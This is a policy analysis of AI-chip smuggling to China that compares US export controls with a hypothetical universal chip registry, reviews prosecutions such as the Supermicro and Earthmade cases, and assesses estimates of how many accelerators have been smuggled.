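# Universal Chip Registries and Unilateral Export Controls as Barriers to Black-Market AI Chips

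## Export controls and chip registries: how each is meant to work

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. The United States uses export controls to restrict where companies may sell the most powerful ones, chiefly to keep them out of China. Sellers need a licence to send these chips to certain countries or buyers. Smugglers get round the controls by buying chips where the sale is legal and secretly moving them on. Under a universal registry, which does not currently exist, states would agree by treaty to record every accelerator above a set size, with its identity, owner and location, and to update the record at each transfer. If every state joined, secret buyers would have no country with looser rules to buy from.

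### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading accelerators, including the H100 of 2022 and its successors, the H200 and B200. AMD sells rival chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC spends months printing the circuits onto wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, and then cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces that do the computing. An H100 die measures about 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for roughly 60, some of which fail testing.

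A bare die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. A further factory step, advanced packaging, joins dies and HBM into a working accelerator. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the accelerators in servers, commonly eight to a machine. The servers go to data centres, either directly through sales to large cloud companies or through distributors and resellers that supply smaller buyers. Smugglers usually enter at this last stage of the supply chain, as customers.

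Because chips differ so much in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one H100. The conversion is easy with "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure used by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 H100e. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of under 2,400, or 0.15 H100e.

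That last figure somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model. H100e is a crude unit that is good enough for estimating the total size of a black market but less good for judging what a particular buyer can do with the chips.

### How US export controls work

An exporter first checks whether the chip's performance exceeds the limits on the Bureau's control list. If it does, the exporter checks the destination country and the end user, meaning the company that will run the chip rather than the distributor that buys it. If either is restricted, the exporter applies for a licence. The Bureau judges applications under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means it will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

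US export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either may need its own licence. The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. But the controls are unilateral, so the United States has to enforce them in places where its officers have no right to enter a warehouse.

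In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security first required licences for sending advanced accelerators, and computers containing them, to China. A year later the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to the slightly slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the first limits, and to some 40 countries. Nvidia's next chip, the H20, fitted under the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 US officials told the company that it needed a licence for that chip too. In July 2025 they promised to grant such licences. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exports from the United States to China and Macau. On 19 November 2026 its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*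 (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reports reach the Bureau. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, was not yet law in December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Early in December the Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill.

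Under the H200 policy, the standard of license review depends on the chip's route and destination. An H200 shipped from the United States to a buyer in Shanghai gets case-by-case review. The same chip shipped to the same buyer from a warehouse in Singapore faces a presumption of denial, as does one sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. For the direct route, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the exporter to certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, to have an independent American laboratory test a sample of each shipment, and to list remote users based in or controlled from eight named countries. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, which has limited the policy's commercial effect.

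The November rule also covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents accelerators in a foreign data centre over the internet. Previously, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to ship chips to about 40 destinations, or to supply companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state anywhere in the world. A seller now also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the computing between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds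 that the control also covers later changes of use, even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the measure as bringing remote access into line with the rules on physical shipment.

Even after these additions, a seller can ship to most of the world without a licence, provided that the buyer has no parent company in a restricted country and the seller does not know of a forbidden use. The licence requirement covers forty-odd countries plus the five additions, which leaves roughly 150. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also counts the United Arab Emirates among the additions, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the Bureau's own summary names only the five. The United States wrote a worldwide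 licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

The controls also apply to chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a restricted company to order accelerators through a front. The November rule left fewer ways to rebut the presumption. Holland & Knight point out that a designer based in Israel, for example, can no longer qualify as "authorized". HBM has been controlled in its own right since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced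 Computing* (2024).

### One chip's life in a registry

Some of these measures already collect part of the data a registry would hold. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Chip Security Act, wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag. Nvidia said in the same week that it would require foreign customers who rent out computing to install software that can report a processor's location for US government audits. But the data would go only to the US government and would cover only chips subject to American law. The system would not cover chips inside the United States or chips that China makes for itself without American technology.

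A universal registry would start at the packaging plant, where the maker would give each finished accelerator an identifier. This could be a serial number, a physical mark, or a cryptographic key stored in the silicon and used to authenticate the chip. The plant would then open an entry listing the model, owner and address. Treaty drafts differ on the details, but the principle is that someone is responsible for the chip from the day it is registered.

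Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia buys a chip. Seller and buyer would each report the sale, so a false report by one would contradict the other's unless they colluded. If the company later moved the chip to another building, it would report that too. Inspectors would visit occasionally, pick chips at random, read their identities and compare them with the registry's entries for that address. An entry without a chip would point to diversion, and a chip without an entry would point to a source the registry had missed. Inspectors could not check every chip, so they would set a detection threshold, which is the number of missing chips their inspections are designed to notice with a stated probability.

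Accelerators eventually fail or become too slow to justify the cost of their electricity. If a holder could close a chip's registry entry just by reporting it as scrapped, they could sell the chip the next day. The registry would therefore close an entry only after certified destruction, with a witness who reads the chip's identity before it is shredded.

### What makes a chip illicit

Under export controls, a chip is illicit because of the country it is in or the country its user's company is run from, whereas under a registry it is illicit because it is unrecorded or is not where the record says. The two definitions classify some ordinary chips differently. The table assumes a treaty that every state has joined.

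| The chip | US export controls | Universal registry |
|---|---|---|
| An H100 declared in Malaysia that a reseller has secretly sent to Shenzhen | Illicit | Illicit |
| An H200 in Shanghai, sold under licence and recorded at its address | Lawful | Lawful |
| An H100 in Texas that its American owner never registered | Lawful | Illicit |
| An H100 moved from Paris to Lyon without notice | Lawful | Illicit until the owner corrects the record |
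| An H100 smuggled into China before the treaty, which its holder declares when the treaty begins | Illicit | Lawful, if the treaty grants an amnesty |

The registry also shifts the burden of proof. Under export controls, an American investigator who finds that a reseller no longer has the chips it bought has reason to be suspicious, but must still show that they went to a forbidden place or recipient. Under a registry, the reseller is in violation if it can't produce either the chips or a record of where they went, even if the inspector doesn't know where they are.

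The last row of the table complicates any comparison. A registry with an amnesty would shrink the black market on its first day just by reclassifying illicit chips as legal, so counting illicit chips before and after would overstate its effect. A fairer measure is the capacity, in H100e, that someone could hold and use without the other parties to the treaty knowing. Declaring a smuggled chip counts as a gain on that measure because the chip is no longer secret, though a government that wanted to keep it out of China may not consider that a gain.

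### The claim to be tested

The case for a registry rests on the claim that, once it is universal, illicit chips can come from only two sources, diverted declared stock and undeclared production. The reasoning is that every chip either has an entry or lacks one. A chip with an entry can be illicit only if it has secretly gone to a user or place that the entry does not show. A chip without one must have been made after the treaty began and never declared.

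The weak step is the last one, because it assumes that every chip without an entry is new, that every state has promised to make entries, and that a chip reaches its secret user as a finished chip. Without those assumptions the sum has more terms:

illicit supply = diverted declared stock + undeclared production + undeclared stock + supply through holdout states + accelerators built from loose components

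The claim sets the last three to zero.

Undeclared stock means chips that existed when the treaty began but that nobody registered. It would include chips smuggled in earlier years and any that buyers hoarded during the treaty negotiations. Holders of smuggled chips would have little reason to come forward without an amnesty. Unlike undeclared production, the stock cannot grow after the first day, and it loses value as chips wear out and newer models outperform them. How much that helps depends on how large the stock is at the start.

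In a holdout state, one that does not join the registry, owning an unrecorded chip breaks no rule, which is the situation smugglers exploit today. Members could refuse to sell to it, but that would be an export control again, with the usual problems of resellers and false end users. Any accelerators the holdout made itself would also count as undeclared production, so a total has to include them under only one of the two headings.

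Loose components are dies, HBM stacks and boards that have not yet been built into an accelerator or have been stripped from one. A registry that first records chips at the packaging plant does not include these components, and a secret packaging line could turn them into working chips. The existing American controls include rules for foundries and for HBM, so they cover more of the production path than a registry of finished units would.

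## Court cases and investigations: how chips leave legal sales

In most known smuggling cases, a front company buys the chips lawfully and names itself or another local firm as the user. Under a registry, those chips would have been declared, so the cases can be used to test at what point each smuggler's actions would have conflicted with the registry's records.

Much of the evidence still consists of unproven allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants across five American prosecutions and reports some guilty pleas and one ruling that excluded key evidence. In the main cases described here, two men and one company have pleaded guilty. A guilty plea establishes what that defendant did but does not prove the charges against the others. The dollar totals in an indictment also remain claims until a defendant admits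 or a court accepts them.

### Gatekeeper and Earthmade: false users

The best-established case, which US officials call Operation Gatekeeper, began with a sale within the United States, which required no export licence. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, agreed through his company Hao Global to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China's account of his plea agreement. Lenovo says the customer falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

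Hsu travelled to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect the chips, according to the Texas news site Covering Katy, and then sent shipping papers that described them only as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore on 25 November and from there to Hong Kong without the required licence. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The department says Hsu and others exported or tried to export goods worth at least $160 million, and that over $50 million of the funding came from wire transfers from China.

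The same operation led to charges against two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates used straw buyers, who purchase in their own name for someone else, and told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that need no licence. Workers at several US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with the name "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The export papers listed generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped to recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods and agreed that they would not mention China. A separate case in Tampa involves a buyer called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

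The Earthmade case of October 2026 follows the more familiar route through a third country. Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a supplier near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China. They put the total at more than $300 million. L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

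Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that, according to the indictment, two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million from January to October 2024. Shipping companies are unusual customers for AI servers. Lui is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, but the charges are still unproven.

### Supermicro: insiders at the seller

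False papers are harder to detect when someone at the seller helps to write them. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. In the scheme alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

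Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. If the allegations hold, the total that reached China is between the two figures. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was a Thai company and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

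As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage access to the sites, and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space so that Company-1 would appear to have room for its purchases. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, says that the men acted against its policies.

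Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

Prosecutors in Taiwan describe a smaller scheme that also had inside help. In August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people, including Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom it called the "central figure", over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 590 chips.

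### How to pass an audit with empty servers

Prosecutors allege that when auditors wanted to see servers that were already in China, Company-1 filled its storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro machines. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, which were replicas, according to the indictment.

Some of the same dummies were used again in December, when the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. On 18 December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies in the warehouse. They used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies, then put the dummies back in Supermicro packaging. Sun later answered the inspectors' questions while posing, prosecutors say, as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The obstruction count in his plea presumably covers this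 episode.

The trick works because a sticker doesn't show whether the machine under it works. An inspector could find every serial number on a list, and the right number of boxes, in a warehouse with no working chips. A much stronger test would be to choose a few machines at random, connect them to power and have each chip report its identity electronically. A shell with no working parts would fail this test, although a better-equipped smuggler might try to copy the electronic identity as well.

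The warehouse should have raised questions too. New accelerators lose value every month, so a genuine cloud company wants to put them to use in a data centre quickly. A customer that keeps thousands of them boxed in storage either has serious construction problems or is lying.

### Megaspeed: a gap without a verdict

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, differs from the other cases because no court or agency has publicly found that it broke the rules. It is under suspicion because two counts of its chips don't match. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg found in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia has reportedly catalogued about 86,000. The research group Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as implying that Megaspeed's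 Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

A diversion of some 50,000 chips would be so large that only Supermicro's, among the criminal cases, might match it. But the gap might also include chips in storage, in transit or at sites nobody had counted. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspectors found none, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. The Malaysian trade ministry, however, says it has not cleared the company.

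The most damaging physical evidence comes from Indonesia, where police searched a site of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they found server racks, apparently still packed, but no accelerators. Its source, an anonymous Indonesian official, also said investigators believe that much of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. The allegation is serious, but an anonymous official's account is weak support for it.

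Other inquiries have produced less. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of an offence by a former Megaspeed director, but are still investigating the company and six other people. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, some with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that these records do not name the final users of the computing or show any hardware reaching China. Washington blacklisted both Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary on 23 November 2026 over concerns about possible diversion, but the case remains open because a blacklisting needs less proof than a conviction.

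### Putting the cases through a registry

A registry could have exposed these schemes through its transfer entries, an inspection of the declared site, or a check that the owner had enough space and power for the chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, and the newest models draw closer to 15. At the price in the Earthmade order, about $280,000 a server, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought nearly 9,000 servers needing around 90 megawatts. Some of its servers held the more expensive B200, so it probably bought fewer servers that each drew more power, but it still needed a very large data centre.

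The table assumes that the prosecutors' accounts are true and that each buyer would have declared the chips to be at the location given in its paperwork.

| Case | Transfer entries alone | Inspection of the declared site | Check on space and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper (Hsu's purchase) | Would look valid | Exposes it once the chips have left | Probably exposes it: 7,000 chips need about 9 megawatts |
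| Earthmade (the 27 servers) | Would look valid, unless the named user is real and denies the purchase | Exposes it | Misses it: many ordinary data centres have room for 27 servers |
| Supermicro | Would look valid | Fails if inspectors read labels; works if they switch servers on | Exposes it only if inspectors verify the leases |
| Taiwan | Would look valid if the insiders file the reports | Exposes it: 74 of 130 servers are absent | Weak: the order needs only about 2 megawatts |
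| Megaspeed | Would list the chips that ought to be present | Would show whether the gap is real | Useful, but cannot tell diverted chips from stored ones |

The first column is discouraging because a register without physical inspection would have accepted the sales in all four criminal cases. Lenovo would have reported selling chips to Hao Global, and Hao Global would have confirmed that it had them. The smuggler would then have left the next move unreported, and the register would have kept showing the chip in Texas or Thailand. Having both sides report a sale helps when one of them is honest and knows something that contradicts the other's report. In the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases, people at the seller were allegedly part of the scheme, while in Gatekeeper the seller was honest but deceived.

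However, transfer entries do make an inspector's work much easier. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 Singapore's law minister could not say whether a batch of servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere, and had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help. More than a year and a half later, Malaysian officials were still trying to match imported AI chips with re-exports. With a registry, an inspector would begin with an address and a list of chips. Customs officers would benefit too, because a chip on its way to Hong Kong is suspicious if its registered location is Texas, however it is described in the shipping papers. But the officers would need to check more than the label, or a "SANDKYAN" sticker would be enough to hide the match.

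Inspection is the most important safeguard in the table, and it need not be extensive when so many servers are missing. If 74 of 130 servers were gone, an inspector who asked to see any five at random would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one missing server. Smaller thefts from larger sites are much harder to catch. The inspector must also choose the date and the sample, since Company-1's executives allegedly helped to manage access during the audits. A yearly visit would have revealed that the Earthmade servers were gone, but too late to stop them from leaving, because they apparently left for China soon after reaching Malaysia.

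The check on space and power, by contrast, costs little and catches a buyer with absurdly large orders, which is presumably why the Supermicro defendants faked leases. An inspector could expose such leases by asking the landlord and the electricity company. But a buyer of 27 servers raises no suspicion, and a smuggler who knew about the check could divide a large order among many small firms.

A registry of owners and locations would also fail to capture some conduct that worries the US government. If Megaspeed kept every chip at its declared address and rented the computing power to Alibaba, the registry would still be correct. The American rule of November 2026 covers remote access, but a registry would need a separate record of users to cover it.

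A universal registry might face different smugglers. The Chinese buyers in these cases wanted chips that American law kept from them. If a treaty let them buy openly and register their chips, many would have no reason to pay a broker or stage a warehouse, unless the export controls stayed in force beside the registry. The cases are therefore good evidence about smuggling methods but weaker evidence about how many people would use them under a treaty. Buyers who still smuggled chips when they could buy them openly would be after secrecy itself, and would probably prepare more carefully than the smugglers in these cases.

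### Routes that no case explains

Court files and customs data can establish particular routes, such as from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, or through Singapore to Hong Kong. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that analyses trade records, also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. All the criminal cases above concern finished chips or servers, so they provide little evidence about other methods of diversion, such as ordering dies from a foundry through a front customer.

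Sometimes the hardware turns up in China without a known source. Chinese tax invoices showed that Sharetronic had sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that their source is unclear. In November 2026 Bloomberg found similar evidence in a loan filing for a data centre in Shanghai. The filing gave the serial number of a GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips, which the borrower had offered as security for 96 million yuan.

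Bloomberg's reporters typed the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte of Taiwan had built it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte would not say who first bought it, so the reporters could not trace it further. This is probably the clearest case of a question a registry would answer. The entry would name the first buyer and every declared owner since, and investigators could start with the last of them. But they would still need to find the rack. In this case, the reporters had help from a borrower who put its serial number in a public document.

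Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* reports that after Lui's arrest, Nvidia called smuggling a losing proposition "legally, economically, and technically". In a release quoted by AP after the Supermicro charges, the company said that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The technical argument has some merit, because parts fail all the time in a cluster of thousands of chips, and an operator without the maker's engineers, software help or replacement parts will lose more computing to breakdowns. A few dozen servers are much easier to keep running. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also claimed that its newest racks were too big to smuggle, but one of them reached Shanghai and a bank lent money against it. This shows that the hardware still has value in China without Nvidia's support, though one rack doesn't prove that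 anyone there is running a large smuggled cluster.

These cases do not show how many chips are smuggled in total. They cover only the schemes that investigators noticed, mostly those within reach of American prosecutors, and leave out smugglers who avoided detection. Adding up the headline sums would also mix goods ordered, goods seized and goods that arrived. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found over three years were worth about $13.4 million, less than 3% of what prosecutors say went to China through Company-1 in a few weeks.

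## Statistical estimates: how many chips have already gone missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the most detailed estimate of total smuggling. It estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

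The figure combines two estimates. The diversion estimate counts chips when they are diverted from legal sales abroad, and the resale estimate counts them when they enter the Chinese market. Almost every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

### Scaling up the known cases

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e total is higher because many of the chips are B200s, which each count as about 2.5 H100e under Epoch AI's conversion, based on 8-bit arithmetic. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the H100e total, though the suspicion against Megaspeed remains unproven.

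The model therefore discounts the list before scaling it up. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers as having reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of diverted computing capacity that has become public. The median rate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

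The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input. The table divides a round 300,000 alleged H100e by that rate. The last column first applies the midpoint of each discount (counting three quarters of Supermicro, half of Megaspeed, then 80% of the resulting total), which reduces the 282,000 H100e on the list to about 153,000.

| Detection rate | 300,000 H100e divided by the rate | 153,000 H100e divided by the rate |
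|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is close to the last column. The main remaining difference is that the full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals. But varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly the whole spread.

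Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It argues that these are better guides than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The argument is reasonable, but the rate could still be 15% or 50%. Large schemes are also easier to notice than small ones, so investigators may have found a bigger share of the smuggled chips than of the smugglers.

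Investigators have certainly not found every diverted chip. The Earthmade case, which involves sales from 2024, came too late for Epoch AI's list. Its $300 million would buy about 8,600 H100s at the price of the order in the indictment, adding only 3% to the alleged total. C4ADS, which searched six months of government records, also believes its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

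Epoch AI is a little too confident in calling it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. Its own combined interval starts at 290,000, which leaves at least a 5% chance that the total is below 300,000, and the diversion estimate alone leaves a greater chance.

### Counting the sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors claiming to sell banned chips, though its reporters spoke to only 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops making the same claim and spoke to only 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year. For 2025, when fewer reports gave a count, it widens the range to between 20 and 200.

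Sales per vendor are even less certain, at 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The model raises the top of that range to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when US restrictions had cut off the H20. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips during those months. The model then adds chips that end users import themselves, on the assumption that about 82% of the trade goes through vendors.

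The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, or roughly 118,000 chips. Dividing by 82% raises that to 144,000. The simulation also includes less typical years, some with both many vendors and very large sales, so the resale estimate has a long upper tail. Over both years, its median is 700,000 H100e and its interval is 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by taking a weighted average of random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale estimate because averaging draws from two skewed distributions raises the median.

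Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to defend. It works best when the errors are independent, because a low draw from one estimate then often offsets a high draw from the other. But several of the same brokers appear in both lists of evidence. The Financial Times also reported $1 billion of smuggled chips during the H20 ban, some of which may have been in the servers described in the Supermicro indictment. If each estimate had an even chance of being the right one, the interval would be about 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

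### Three estimates from much the same evidence

Before Epoch AI, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Their estimate appeared in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They too multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each sold, using press reports. In October 2023, they had given even odds that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500 chips, so new reporting raised their central estimate more than tenfold.

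Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives nearly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fakes. Two brokers could also advertise the same chips.

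ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added its estimate for 2025 to an existing estimate for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100e over the two years. Its simulation for 2025 first produced a median of 240,000 H100e. After news of the Supermicro charges, the author raised the lower bound, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI compares them.

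| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025 while their computing capacity tripled, mainly because smugglers switched to B200s and similar chips. Different guesses about the mix of chips also explain much of the gap between the estimates in H100e. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, with older A100s making up most of the rest.

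The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share data and assumptions. ChinaTalk builds on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses CNAS's range for the number of vendors that year and its usual range for sales per vendor. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters mostly met sellers who exaggerated their stock, every estimate would be too high. The top of the CNAS interval for 2024 is also about 45 times the bottom, so almost any plausible figure would fall inside it.

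A companion ChinaTalk article provides one check from a different starting point. It estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its AI models, and reached roughly the same national total, 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only a sixth of that total, so the smuggling figure could be wrong by half and the totals would still roughly match. Trade statistics are a more promising check. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found them consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. This supports the idea of a trade worth billions, though the statistics could also have lawful explanations.

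### Chips with no known owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how many chips are unaccounted for by starting from total production, whereas the smuggling estimates start from evidence of illegal sales. It takes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to a category called "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They give no calculation for that last step, so the million is an informed guess.

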